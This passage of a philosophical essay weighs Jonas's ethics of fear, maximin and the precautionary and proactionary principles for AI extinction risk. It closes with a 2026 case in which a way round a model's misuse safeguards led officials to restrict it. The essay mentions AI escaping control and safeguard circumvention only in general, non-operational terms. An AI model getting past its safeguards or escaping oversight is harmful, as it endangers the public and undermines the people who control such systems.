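He considers the reply that gloomy ethicists are a useful counterweight to an industry that oversells its products. He answers that other groups already counter the industry, including legislators who want to regulate, unions that want to protect jobs, and a public that fears losses, so society might be too gloomy about AI even without the ethicists. That may be so, but if we don't know whether society is too gloomy or too optimistic, we can't tell whether the ethicists make the imbalance worse. *Empirical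 AI Ethics* (2025) reports the opposite complaint, that mainstream AI ethics often serves as public relations for companies, which critics call "ethics washing". Both complaints could be true of different people, since an academic gains by finding problems, while a company's in-house ethicist may gain by finding few.

Königs concludes only that readers should discount the field's overall gloom while still judging each alleged problem on its merits. In an example he borrows, a nurse tells a doctor who has prescribed a treatment that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor should trust the diagnosis less and recheck it, but has no new reason to think the patient is well. Königs thinks even a slight chance of a catastrophically destructive superintelligence matters.

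Königs's argument therefore weakens the case for Jonas less than it might seem to. Jonas's rule doesn't cover unexplained diagnoses or blame for drone strikes. And Königs's explanation, the pressure to publish in ethics journals, doesn't fit the industry leaders who warned of extinction in 2023. They may have had other motives, since a warning about how powerful a product is can also advertise it.

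Bracanović agrees with Königs about the excess and traces part of it to evolution. Missing a predator could kill an animal, while mistaking a shadow for one wasted only a little time, so natural selection favoured brains that see agents too readily. Chatbots trigger this tendency. Users of ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966, already credited it with intelligence and empathy. Bracanović hypothesises that ethicists are no more immune than anyone else, but says nobody has studied this. The tendency matters less than he suggests for the danger of losing control, because a program that can carry out a long series of steps on its own may do harm whether or not it wants anything.

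He adds that people have often panicked about a technology and then calmed down, as they did with early portable cameras. That is some reason to distrust a first reaction, but people can also get used to harmful things.

The story about predators supports Jonas in one way. The oversensitive detector was worth having because missing a predator was so much worse than a false alarm, and Jonas gives much the same reason for acting on the bad forecast. But people may count the size of a harm twice, once in deciding how much to spend on preventing it and again in estimating how likely it is. Suppose an accident would cause $1 billion of damage and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. It makes sense to spend up to $1 million to prevent it, and that figure already accounts for the size of the damage. If fear pushes the estimate up to 1 in 100, the limit rises to $10 million, ten times too much.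 Jonas's rule is meant to govern action, not belief, but people who work to make themselves afraid may well change their beliefs too.

### Was Jonas a technophobe?

The French philosopher Gérard Lebrun, who was influential in Brazil, made a blunter complaint in a 1996 essay on technophobia. Oliveira (2022), in *Para uma ethical turn da tecnologia*, sets out Lebrun's case to refute it. Lebrun relied heavily on two articles in which Bernard Sève questioned whether fear is any good as a method of discovery or a means of persuasion. He also drew on Jean-Pierre Séris's discussion of technophobia in the preface to a 1994 book on technology.

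Lebrun counted Jonas among the best-known of the thinkers who go from marvelling at technology to dreading it. He argued that Jonas's imperative would paralyse technical initiative and put governments or committees of sages in charge of research they don't understand. He also thought that frightened people forget that we rely on engineers to fix problems, such as when we want to recycle waste or build engines that don't pollute.

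Most of the people who work out how to monitor an AI model, or stop it from helping someone make a weapon, are engineers, and they need models to work on. If fear of AI drove them out of the field, existing systems would become less safe.

Jelson Oliveira, a Brazilian philosopher, replies that Jonas was not technophobic, because he was not hostile to technological development itself. Jonas regarded technology as a human vocation and wanted restraint only where it threatens life. He objected to the claim that research should be free of all ethical limits. Oliveira also stresses that Jonas spoke of "voluntary" brakes, and takes this to mean that scientists and engineers would apply them to their own work. On this reading, Jonas wants to redirect technology from within, without outsiders having to stop it.

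This seems to me enough to reject the label, but not to dismiss the worry about paralysis. Oliveira himself quotes Jonas as wanting to bring the gallop of technology under "extra-technological" control, which sounds like a brake from outside. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a “strong” normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, quotes a passage from Jonas's memoirs saying that "certain limitations on freedom are going to be essential" for survival. Voluntary restraint is also hard to keep up in a competitive industry, because a laboratory that holds back alone may fall behind. If the laboratories need an agreement and somebody to enforce it, Lebrun's question about who controls the brake applies again.

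Oliveira replies that some damage, such as the extinction of species, cannot be repaired. Lebrun is right about errors that engineers can correct, such as a program misreading scans, but Oliveira is right about a program that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to correct it.

Oliveira also cites an earlier defender, Nathalie Frogneux, who argues that Jonas treated fear as the best substitute for virtue and true wisdom, not as a virtue itself, let alone the whole of ethics. This is a good answer to the charge that Jonas replaced moral reasoning with dread, but it makes the question of whether people fear the right dangers more pressing. Knowing which dangers to fear takes wisdom, so people who need a substitute for it are badly placed to notice when they fear the wrong ones.

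Jean Greisch calls it a caricature to present Jonas as one more Cassandra spreading a paralysing fear. He also uses a distinction between two French words for fear, *crainte*, which is fear with known reasons, and *peur*, which is fear without any. Greisch is right about what Jonas intended, but that doesn't determine how a frightening message will affect the people who hear it. The distinction also doesn't help someone who is afraid of AI tell which kind of fear they have, since people with bad reasons for fear usually think their reasons are good.

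### Fear as a call to action

Near the end of the 1979 book, Jonas himself made a more useful distinction between fear that dissuades people from acting and the fear that belongs to responsibility, which calls on them to act. This second kind is fear for something in their care. Franzini Tibaldeo notes that Jonas also called hope "a condition for action", and that the right kind of fear should inspire a "courage of responsibility", which takes resolve and promptness as well as moderation. A parent afraid for a feverish child phones a doctor. Likewise, someone afraid of what AI might do to humanity can test models for dangerous abilities or press governments for a treaty.

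So Jonas wanted people to act rather than freeze, but being told to act doesn't tell them what to do. The parent can rely on medicine for that. With AI, fear for humanity might lead one official to ban a new model and another to rush it so that a hostile state doesn't get there first. If the same fear can drive both a halt and an arms race, people need something besides fear to choose between them.

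Magnus Ferguson, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, asks what it could mean to say that people ought to fear. It could mean that the fear fits the facts, unlike a child's fear of monsters under the bed, that the fear is useful, or that a good person would feel it. A fear can fit the facts without being useful. A diver in trouble has reason to be afraid, but panic makes it harder to reach the surface safely. Similarly, a government may be right to fear that a rival will build dangerous AI, but still do harm if that fear makes it cut back on safeguards.

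Ferguson thinks Jonas goes further and demands that people make themselves feel the fear. This seems unreasonable, because nobody can produce an emotion on command. Ferguson's solution comes from Aristotle, who connected fear with imagination and thought that imagination is partly up to us. A driver who once narrowly avoided a crash at a junction can deliberately recall it when approaching that junction again. On this reading, Jonas demands that we imagine what might happen to future people and reconsider our feelings in that light.

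Understood this way, the demand seems reasonable, and someone could meet it and still conclude that a particular danger is remote. But Aristotle also observed that fear makes its object seem close at hand. This suits Jonas's purposes, because future people are easy to ignore, but it is what Sunstein objects to. Somebody who spends an evening imagining the loss of control over AI may well think it more likely the next morning, without having learned anything new about AI.

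Ferguson defends Jonas's demand as coherent but thinks Jonas has little to say about who should be afraid, whether that includes children, and how afraid they should be. Fear can also turn into despair or stubborn denial, and what people think they have learned from it may be false. Jonas saw at least part of the difficulty, writing that "what is most feared is not necessarily what most deserves to be feared."

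### The forecasts that were meant to keep fear accurate

As a safeguard, Jonas wanted scientific forecasting to come before fear. Dinneen quotes him as calling this forecasting a "science of hypothetical prediction" or "comparative futurology". For the environment, it meant combining the work of biologists, chemists, geologists, economists, engineers and others. For AI, computer scientists would have to work with people who study epidemics, labour markets and war. Oliveira says that such forecasting would itself need a lot of AI, in which case people who worry about AI may need to use it to find out whether they are right.

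Good forecasts would correct several of the errors on Sunstein's list. Forecasters who have to put a number on a danger can't ignore its probability, and those who have to trace the effects of both a ban and a new model are less likely to miss the side effects. But Jonas needed the science mainly to supply scenarios, and a bare possibility was enough for that. He also accepted that numerical predictions about the environment were still uncertain even within a single discipline.

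When forecasts are in doubt, Jonas's rule is to act on the worse one, so the frightening scenario has more influence when the science is poorer. He limits this by requiring that the scenario be well grounded, a safeguard that is most needed in those cases. But somebody has to judge whether a scenario meets that requirement, and a person who has just made an effort to be frightened may set the standard too low.

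The exercise is also lopsided, because Jonas gives people a duty to imagine what a technology could destroy but not what could go wrong without it. A defender could fix this and still keep the heuristics of fear. Forecasters could write down their estimates before anyone starts imagining, and people could then picture the worst results of a halt as carefully as those of going ahead. Anyone who wanted to change an estimate afterwards would have to cite new evidence. It would also help if some forecasters had nothing to gain from either alarm or reassurance.

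With these changes, I think Jonas's method could meet much of Sunstein's criticism for dangers that people can forecast reasonably well. Extinction is a harder case, because people learn whose judgement to trust by seeing how predictions turn out, such as a prediction that a model will manage some task by next summer, and nobody would be left to compare the forecasts if extinction happened. A good record on short-range questions is some evidence of good judgement about the long range, but even the best forecasters may disagree widely about the chance that AI will end humanity, or decline to give a number.

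## Choosing by the worst case when probabilities are unknown

Governments have to decide what to allow even if forecasters can't put a number on the chance that AI will end humanity. Without probabilities, they can't compare expected losses, because that means multiplying each loss by its probability. They can still compare the worst outcome of each option and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin.

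Suppose a state is deciding whether to let a new AI system run its electricity grid (the figures are invented).

| Option | If the system is sound | If the system is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the grid | Gain of $50 million | Loss of $20 million |
| Keep the human operators | No change | No change |

Under maximin, the state keeps the operators, because handing over the grid could lose $20 million and keeping them can't lose anything. If engineers knew the chance *p* that the system is faulty, the state could calculate the expected gain from handing over the grid, in millions of dollars, as 50(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 50 − 70*p*, which is positive whenever *p* is below about 71 percent. Even if they knew only that *p* lay between 10 and 40 percent, the expected gain would be between $22 million and $43 million, so the state should hand over the grid. Maximin becomes tempting when the engineers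 know almost nothing about *p*.

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't. Knightian uncertainty now usually means that people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, quotes John Maynard Keynes's 1937 examples, including the prospect of a European war and the price of copper in twenty years' time. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King think people can't assign probabilities to pandemics, nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" either, and that trying to do so misleads people.

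One alternative to maximin is to treat every possibility as equally likely, but then the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. If the list is that AI either ends humanity or doesn't, extinction gets a probability of one half. If we then split survival into a case where AI takes power and a case where it doesn't, the probability of extinction drops to one third without any new evidence. Another alternative is to wait for better information, which works well if the danger stays the same in the meantime but badly if it grows.

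### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The best-known defence of maximin comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know what place they would have in it. He thought they would look to the worst place they might end up in. But he didn't recommend maximin for decisions in general. He considered it a rule of thumb for situations with three features:

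1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about anything they might gain above the minimum that maximin secures for them.
3. The other options could turn out in ways they could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to rebuild the precautionary principle. In his example, you must choose between two options without knowing the odds. With option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. With option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Maximin favours B, and so would nearly everyone, because an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. But A might be the better choice if you learned that it almost always pays out and that B almost always leads to the slap. A might also be better if the $100 would pay for an operation your child needs to survive, even if you still knew nothing about the odds.

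Under Gardiner's principle, people should take precautions against the worst case when all three of Rawls's conditions hold. He adds that the threat must be credible, which rules out far-fetched stories about how almost anything could lead to disaster. This requirement is in some tension with the condition that nobody has reliable probabilities, since calling a story far-fetched means judging how likely it is. But people can be confident that a danger isn't negligible without knowing whether its probability is 2 percent or 30.

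This version of precaution lets people choose between two harmful options by comparing their worst cases. It therefore escapes Sunstein's objection that precaution forbids every option, at least when one worst case is clearly worse than the other. But it covers far fewer cases than most supporters of strong precaution wanted. It wouldn't settle the arsenic limit, for example, because officials had estimates of the deaths on each side.

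Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. He thought a reasonable case could be made that genetically modified crops meet them too, and the political theorist Jon Elster had earlier applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein now considers those two examples badly out of date. Some of the examples used for AI will probably age in the same way, since a worst case whose probability nobody can estimate today may look remote in twenty years.

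*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim that his principle captures what people find sensible about precaution in the central cases. It argues that a handful of practices from navigation do this better, and that nobody can rank them from weak to strong. If that is right, a critic can't show that caution about AI is unreasonable just by showing that AI doesn't fit Gardiner's conditions, because there may be other good reasons for caution.

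### Sunstein's defence of maximin

Sunstein, known for his earlier criticism of precaution, argued in *Averting Catastrophe* (2021) that officials may need maximin when they lack important information and the worst case would be catastrophic. In a 2024 paper on regulation under Knightian uncertainty, with AI among its examples, he replied to four objections to using maximin under such uncertainty.

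Sunstein begins with the objection that maximin is trivial. If one dollar would remove a catastrophic danger of unknown probability, people should obviously pay it, and they don't need a philosophical principle to know that. In the cases people argue about, precaution means giving up a lot. Sunstein accepts this, and says that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. For him, the question is therefore whether officials should ever follow maximin when it means large losses.

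Sunstein thinks people can often decide without probabilities whether to follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. They can ask how much worse one worst case is than the other and how much they would give up to avoid it. Suppose one option's outcomes range from −5 to 10 and another's from −6 to 15. Following maximin means choosing the first. If the numbers are dollars, that means giving up a possible extra $5 to avoid losing one more, which seems overcautious. But if the step from −5 to −6 is the difference between life and death, the choice makes sense. Similarly, if a new technology might bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, following maximin means banning it, and Sunstein thinks a government that can easily bear the loss might reject the ban.

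Economists raised a different objection to Rawls: only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose by maximin. Suppose one option offers a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of something terrible, while the other offers a 60 percent chance of something very bad and a 40 percent chance of something just short of terrible. Maximin favours the second option, which is absurd. Sunstein replies that the choice is absurd because the probabilities are known, and that maximin is for people who don't know them. He concedes that the objection can work when people know that the probability lies within a low range. If everyone agreed that the chance of an AI catastrophe was between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, defenders of maximin would have to explain why such a small chance should outweigh everything else.

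Some economists deny that Knightian uncertainty exists. Milton Friedman argued that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every conceivable event, because their choices reveal one. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' reactions to cars and strangers also reveal probabilities in this sense, yet the dogs, like people, may still face situations in which the odds are unknown. He doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent.

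Phillips-Robins sides with Friedman and rejects the precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, including those from AI. One argument is that people who won't keep track of their probabilities can end up accepting combinations of bets that are certain to lose money. Somebody might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if AI causes a disaster by 2040, and another 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't, spending $1.20 to win $1. One reply is that nobody has to bet. Phillips-Robins answers that people can't avoid decisions the way they can turn down bets, and that a regulator who decides whether to allow a technology is acting on some probability even if nobody writes it down.

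A regulator's decision does seem to imply a probability, but a probability inferred from a decision can't be a reason for making it. The inference is more useful as a check. A government that refuses to spend $1 billion on removing a danger that could cost $100 trillion is acting as if the chance were below 1 in 100,000. Once somebody points this out, the government has to say whether it believes the chance is that low. The practical disagreement with Sunstein is also smaller than it looks, because Phillips-Robins wants agencies to explain carefully in words any figures that rest on tiny chances of enormous losses.

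Sunstein thinks the strongest objection is that Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials usually have some data, or can at least place a probability within a range, such as 1 to 5 percent. He largely agrees, but thinks that these rare cases do arise and that we are living with some of them.

Worst-case reasoning may be defensible even when the probabilities are known. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown odds from risk-avoidance, which means giving more weight to worse scenarios even when their probabilities are known. It argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for the precautionary principle. In the grid example, suppose the engineers know that the system has a 40 percent chance of being faulty. The expected gain from handing over the grid is then $22 million. But an official who wants to avoid risk might count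 that 40 percent as if it were 80. The weighted value, in millions of dollars, is then 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 20 = −6, so the official keeps the human operators.

This is close to Jonas's remark that the prophecy of doom should get more of a hearing, since a large enough gain could still outweigh the danger. It also means that Phillips-Robins could be right about probabilities without defeating the case for caution. But somebody has to decide how much extra weight to give the bad outcome, and the decision can depend on that weight. If the official had counted the 40 percent as 60 instead of 80, the result would have been 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 20 = 8, in favour of handing over the grid.

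### A society that guards against everything

Sunstein thinks that following maximin everywhere could ruin a society. He imagines one that faces ten, twenty or a thousand hazards that might be catastrophic and whose probabilities are unknown. It faces as many others that would be bad or extremely bad but not catastrophic, with known probabilities of between 1 and 90 percent. It can eliminate any of them, but only at a high cost. Maximin requires it to start with the potentially catastrophic ones, and after eliminating even one, it may have nothing left to spend on an extremely bad hazard that is 90 percent likely to occur.

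Maximin doesn't help a government divide its budget among the dangers of AI, engineered viruses, nuclear war and asteroids, because extinction is equally bad whatever causes it. If the government spent everything on controlling AI, it would have nothing left for the viruses. To divide the money, it needs at least a rough idea of which danger is more likely, or of how much safety it can buy with each dollar.

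Sunstein nevertheless concludes that strong protective measures against AI can be reasonable if the catastrophe is genuine, its probability is unknown, and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He says the same about pandemics and climate change. He responds "well, so be it" to the possibility that people will take too many precautions.

This doesn't retract Sunstein's earlier argument, which attacked a principle that treats every plausible harm as a reason for regulation. He now defends precaution against a few extreme harms, after considering its downsides. He doesn't say that strong measures are obligatory, or which ones he has in mind. Still, his conclusion fits awkwardly with his conditions for using maximin. He says it makes most sense when neither option offers hugely greater gains and when following it doesn't lead to extremely significant losses, but he also says AI might offer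 extraordinary gains. He acknowledges that decision theory can't settle the hardest cases and that people have to use their judgement, so his view of AI is probably best read as such a judgement.

### How much AI's benefits matter

The condition that people care little about further gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. During a halt, people would keep their current models, medicine and incomes. A healthy, comfortable person might be content with that, but a patient whose tumour no existing drug can treat would not be, because the supposedly safe minimum for that patient is death. Rawls was describing someone choosing a minimum they could live with themselves, whereas a government that halts AI is choosing for both the comfortable person and the patient.

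Whether a halt meets Gardiner's condition also depends on its length. If advanced AI would bring benefits for thousands of years, a two-year pause gives up only a tiny part of them, as long as humanity survives to enjoy the rest, while a permanent ban gives up all of them. Someone who considers humanity's whole future could therefore argue that a short pause meets the condition. But a later cure is worth nothing to the people who would die during the pause. The answer therefore depends on whose gains count, which Gardiner's principle doesn't determine.

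Many protective measures involve far smaller losses than a halt. Suppose a government required companies to spend two weeks testing each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. Unless the delay let a rival take a decisive lead, hardly anything would be lost, and Gardiner's conditions would support the rule. This brings back the objection that the principle is trivial, because it gives its clearest support to measures that are easy to justify without it. But the principle is still useful, because companies often resist even undemanding rules on the ground that nobody has shown how likely the danger is, and Gardiner gives a government a reason to act without knowing the probability.

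A halt might also lead to extinction, if a pandemic that AI would have prevented could wipe out humanity. Both options would then have the same worst outcome, and maximin couldn't choose between them. Sunstein says that when two options have roughly equal downsides and one has an immeasurably better upside, people should choose that one, which here would mean building AI. Anyone who uses maximin to defend a halt therefore has to show that extinction is a credible result of building AI but not of waiting.

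### What people may stake on behalf of others

Gardiner's principle depends on what people care about, while Jonas asks what they are entitled to gamble with. In *El principio de responsabilidad*, the Spanish edition of his main book, Jonas (1979) starts from the idea that every action is partly a bet, because nobody fully controls how it turns out. Strictly speaking, people may not bet other people's interests, since those interests don't belong to them. But he says nobody could live that way, because people's lives are so entangled that whatever one person risks affects others, and even deliberate inaction has this effect. Everyone therefore takes on some guilt by acting, and at this stage Jonas rules out only recklessness, such as risking something important to others for a trivial purpose. He allows people to be reckless with their own property and even their own lives, although they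 may have other duties that count against it.

The French philosopher Paul Ricœur warned that unlimited responsibility for consequences would make all action impossible (reported in Moser 2016, *Verantwortung im Spannungsfeld zwischen Machtentfaltung und Verletzlichkeit*). Jonas partly avoids this problem by accepting some unavoidable guilt.

Jonas then asks whether people may stake everything that others have, including their lives. He answers that they may never do so for a selfish purpose, even to save their own lives. But he makes an exception for political leaders who act in the interest of the people they put at risk. He argues that people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil, so a leader may go to war and risk the nation's existence if the alternative is terrible enough, but may not take the same risk for a magnificent future.

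This is why improvement, which Jonas takes to be the aim of technology's great projects, can't justify risking everything. People could do without the improvement, but in pursuing it they may lose something they can't do without.

Jonas allows desperate gambles, but not with humanity as a whole. He thinks a leader may risk the nation only on the assumption that other people and a living world will remain if the gamble fails. A leader therefore may not use a weapon that could destroy humanity, even to save the nation. Leaders can also suppose that their own people would agree to a risk taken for their sake, but nobody can suppose that future humanity agrees to its own non-existence or dehumanisation. Jonas would disregard such an agreement anyway, because he thinks humanity has an unconditional duty to exist. He therefore denies humanity the right to suicide that he allows an individual may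 have.

From this he derives the axiom that nobody may ever stake the existence or essence of humanity. For humanity, he says, inadequate palliatives are better than a promising cure that might kill the patient, though individual patients may choose differently for themselves. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.)

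Jonas describes his rule as a reversal of Descartes, who treated whatever was doubtful as false in order to find certainty. When people are deciding whether to risk humanity, Jonas wants them to treat a doubtful disaster as certain. He also compares the rule with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should give up the brief pleasures of this life for the possibility of an eternal one. Jonas objects that if there is no afterlife, this life is all anyone has, and it is infinitely valuable compared with nothing. Pascal's gambler could therefore also lose something of infinite value. Jonas thinks his own rule escapes this objection because it forbids bets that could leave people with nothing.

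### Where Jonas parts from Gardiner

In Gardiner's example, you risk being shot yourself, and the question is whether you want the extra $50 enough. If the bullet would hit a stranger instead, most people would say that you may not choose A, even for $1 million that you badly wanted, because the life at risk isn't yours. Jonas's argument works like this altered example. He can grant that AI's benefits would be enormous and that people care about them, because his prohibition doesn't depend on their size. This gives him an answer where Gardiner's conditions fail, but he has to defend the prohibition itself.

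A critic can question the distinction between improving life and escaping an evil. Jonas rules out technology as a reason for taking risks because people can do without improvements, but he considers ending the intolerable a better reason. Someone dying of cancer could fairly say that a cure would end something intolerable. This is a strong objection to his claim about why people develop technology, but not to his axiom. If a leader may not endanger humanity to save a whole nation, a doctor may not do so to save any number of patients.

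The argument about consent is weaker. Shortly after making it, Jonas says that what doesn't exist makes no claims and has no rights to violate. If humanity dies out, later generations will never exist, so it is hard to see how their lack of consent could make the gamble wrong unless there is already a duty to ensure that there are future people. Jonas accepts this and bases the prohibition on that duty.

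Critics can also deny that we have a duty to ensure humanity's survival. Theis quotes Jonas's admission that it is not at all easy to justify an obligation to something that doesn't yet exist, and that it may be impossible without religion. Jonas's attempt starts from the question of whether there ought to be something rather than nothing. He argues that living things have purposes, that nature therefore contains values, and that those values give us a reason to preserve it. A critic may accept that a cat has a purpose in stalking a mouse and still not see why this obliges anybody to keep the human species going for ever.

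The duty is also demanding. In the 1972 lecture, Jonas says that humanity ought to continue even if unhappiness always outweighs happiness, and even if immorality outweighs morality. Other people want humanity to survive because they expect most future lives to be good. That reason lets them weigh risks against benefits, so they might accept a small risk of extinction if AI would make those lives much better.

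Jonas writes that mere possibilities of this kind are unacceptable risks, and that no opposing possibility makes them more acceptable. He also calls deliberate inaction a bet, so the wager argument would forbid every option if he did not separately require that a danger be well grounded.

But a critic who rejects the metaphysics still has to answer the earlier steps of the argument, which concern people who exist and can object. If an AI system wiped out humanity, more than eight billion people would die, and hardly any of them have agreed to the risk. Jonas lets leaders gamble with their own people's lives for those people's sake and to avert something terrible. A company that gambles for profit, or to beat its competitors, has no such excuse. If it says it is acting for everyone's benefit, it needs some reason to think the people whose lives it is risking would agree.

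## The proactionary principle and who must prove what

Asking an AI company to justify the risks it takes puts the burden of proof on the company. In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More argues that the freedom to innovate is so valuable that the burden should instead fall on anyone who proposes to restrict it. More is a transhumanist, someone who wants people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing.

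The principle came out of the Vital Progress Summit, run in 2004 by More's transhumanist organisation, the Extropy Institute. The keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Aubrey de Grey, who studies ageing. They had been criticising the precautionary principle and wanted a replacement. More's first version had seven parts. A July 2005 revision, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), has ten, although the introduction gives the number as nine.

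| Part (July 2005) | What people should do | First version |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Put the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions | The same |
| Objectivity | Forecast by an explicit, published method, using disinterested experts and a devil's advocate | Only available science and an allowance for common biases |
| Comprehensiveness | Compare all reasonable options, including doing nothing, and count lost opportunities | Lost opportunities, but not the option of doing nothing |
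| Openness | Hear from everyone who may be affected | Absent |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | Absent |
| Triage | Deal with known and proven threats before hypothetical ones | The same |
| Symmetrical treatment | Judge technological risks on the same basis as natural ones | The same |
| Proportionality | Restrict only what is both fairly likely to do harm and severe, and no more than the harm warrants | The same |
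| Priorities | Put human life before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, and irreversible harms before passing ones | Nearly the same |
| Later review | Set a trigger for revisiting the decision once conditions may have changed | Absent |

More also changed the opening. At first he addressed only people who propose restrictions. By 2005 he was giving responsibilities to those who develop and deploy technologies as well, though he did not change who had the burden of proof.

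In November, More (2005) posted an almost final text of *The Proactionary Principle* to a mailing list. It folded triage into the priorities and added a part on trade-offs. He wanted people to make their own trade-offs wherever feasible, because they value different things. That works for a patient deciding whether to try an experimental drug, but it doesn't help somebody who would rather not live alongside a dangerous AI system, because nobody can opt out of a risk to the whole species.

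### More's complaints about precaution

More finds six faults in the precautionary principle. He says its users imagine the worst a technology could do while assuming that going without it is harmless. They neglect proven dangers, especially natural ones such as infection and famine. They forget that regulation can damage people's health, and they overlook the benefits of technology. They portray innovators as reckless, then make them prove safety. Finally, they abandon the common law approach, which makes people pay for injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. More compares precaution to an injunction, an order to stop, except that no court has heard the evidence and nobody is held responsible for the harm the order causes.

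Much of this resembles Sunstein's criticism, but Sunstein argues that precaution gives no guidance, whereas More thinks it holds back progress. More claims that applying it widely in the past would have denied people X-rays, electricity and chlorinated water. This historical claim has to be checked case by case.

More's complaints are strongest against a rule that he worded himself, which forbids developing a technology without scientific proof that it will do no harm. Nobody could supply that proof. Jonas's rule is much narrower and doesn't stop anyone from chlorinating water. Still, Jonas did tell people to act on the worst case, and a government that follows him could spend money on a speculative danger when the same money would have saved lives if spent on a proven one.

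### Others who share More's default

Steve Fuller, a professor of social epistemology at the University of Warwick, developed a different version of the principle with Veronika Lipinska in *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014). More's main aim is to keep regulators out of innovators' way, whereas Fuller wants the state to take risks on the public's behalf. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, he cites the New Deal and the social experiments of the 1960s as precedents. He expects people to get hurt, and thinks supporters should say so openly and work out what would count as adequate compensation. He would keep precaution as a side constraint and put the burden of proof on anyone who invokes it in a particular case.

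In *Knowing and acting*, Holbrook and Briggle (2013) connect Fuller's attitude with maximax, the rule of choosing the option whose best outcome is best. In the electricity grid example, maximax requires handing over the grid for the chance of gaining $50 million, however likely a fault is. More's principle doesn't require this, because he wants measures to be proportionate to the probability of harm as well as its size. A person could therefore accept More's principle without sharing Fuller's appetite for risk.

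Fuller also sees a benefit in bad forecasting. People who promote giant engineering projects tend to overestimate the benefits and underestimate the costs, and he thinks many projects would never get finished without both errors. But if the project is an AI system that might escape control, the same errors make people more likely to build it when they shouldn't.

The best-known version of More's default in American policy debates is "permissionless innovation". Thierer, Castillo O’Sullivan and Russell recommended it for AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2017), citing the light regulation of the early internet. They would allow experiments unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will cause serious harm, and they say any problems "can be addressed later".

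Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, call their version the innovation principle. In ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), they argue that governments should encourage innovation because the great majority of new technologies benefit society and pose risks that are "modest and not irreversible". They accept regulation where markets, courts and existing laws won't manage a risk and the potential harm is more than minor. They also accept precaution for nuclear power, because a mistake could be catastrophic.

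They did not think AI belonged in that category, and dismissed as nonsense Elon Musk's warning that it threatened civilisation. So they disagree with Jonas partly about facts. If advanced AI could do at least as much damage as a nuclear accident, their own reasoning supports precaution.

Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, treats these principles as names for the same idea, that people should presume an innovation innocent until somebody proves it guilty. He would reserve the most extreme controls for harms that are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". The scope of this exception depends on how one reads the "or". If one of these features is enough, the exception covers cars and kitchen knives, but if a harm needs all of them, it excludes extinction from AI, which few people consider highly probable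 and immediate. People who agree about the default can also disagree about what it permits. Thierer puts autonomous weapons in the exception, whereas Castro and McLaughlin count a ban on them among the unwise policies, because it would slow research that civilians could also use.

Thierer has also defended this approach before Congress, complaining in *Adam Thierer Testimony* of "fear-based regulatory policies" from Europe and American states. The Trump administration used to sound much the same. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", but a new model later made officials reconsider, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

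In 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government was considering letting companies release advanced models only after someone had proved them safe, as with new drugs. Chilson and Thierer (2026), in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, replied that such a rule is reassuring only until someone has to say what counts as safe, who decides, and how long the proof would take. Companies often replace an AI model after 10 to 15 months, while a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop. People can also use a model for almost anything, whereas a drug has a specific use. Chilson and Thierer accept voluntary testing, common standards and a rapid response to concrete threats, but they don't want releases to wait for permission.

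The proactionary argument works well against a demand for safety in general, because no test could show that a model will never hurt anyone. But testers can check whether a model gives a novice working instructions for a nerve agent, and a government could require a company to pass that test without asking it to prove anything impossible.

### One release under both principles

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released an AI model called Fable 5. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) describes it as a commercial version of the company's powerful Mythos model, with strict safeguards against misuse. Within days, government officials learned of a way round some of the safeguards and asked Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, and on 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Since the company couldn't check its users' nationality, it shut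 both models off for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the government lifted the ban on 30 June, after Anthropic had added protections against a cybersecurity risk that Amazon researchers had found.

Here is how the decisions might have gone if everyone had followed one principle or the other.

| Situation | Strong precaution | More's principle |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers might use the model to break into computers | The danger counts | The danger counts |
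| Waiting would also do harm, for example by depriving defenders of the model | Officials may ignore this | Officials must count this |
| Nobody can show how likely the harm is | Anthropic holds the model back | Anthropic releases it |
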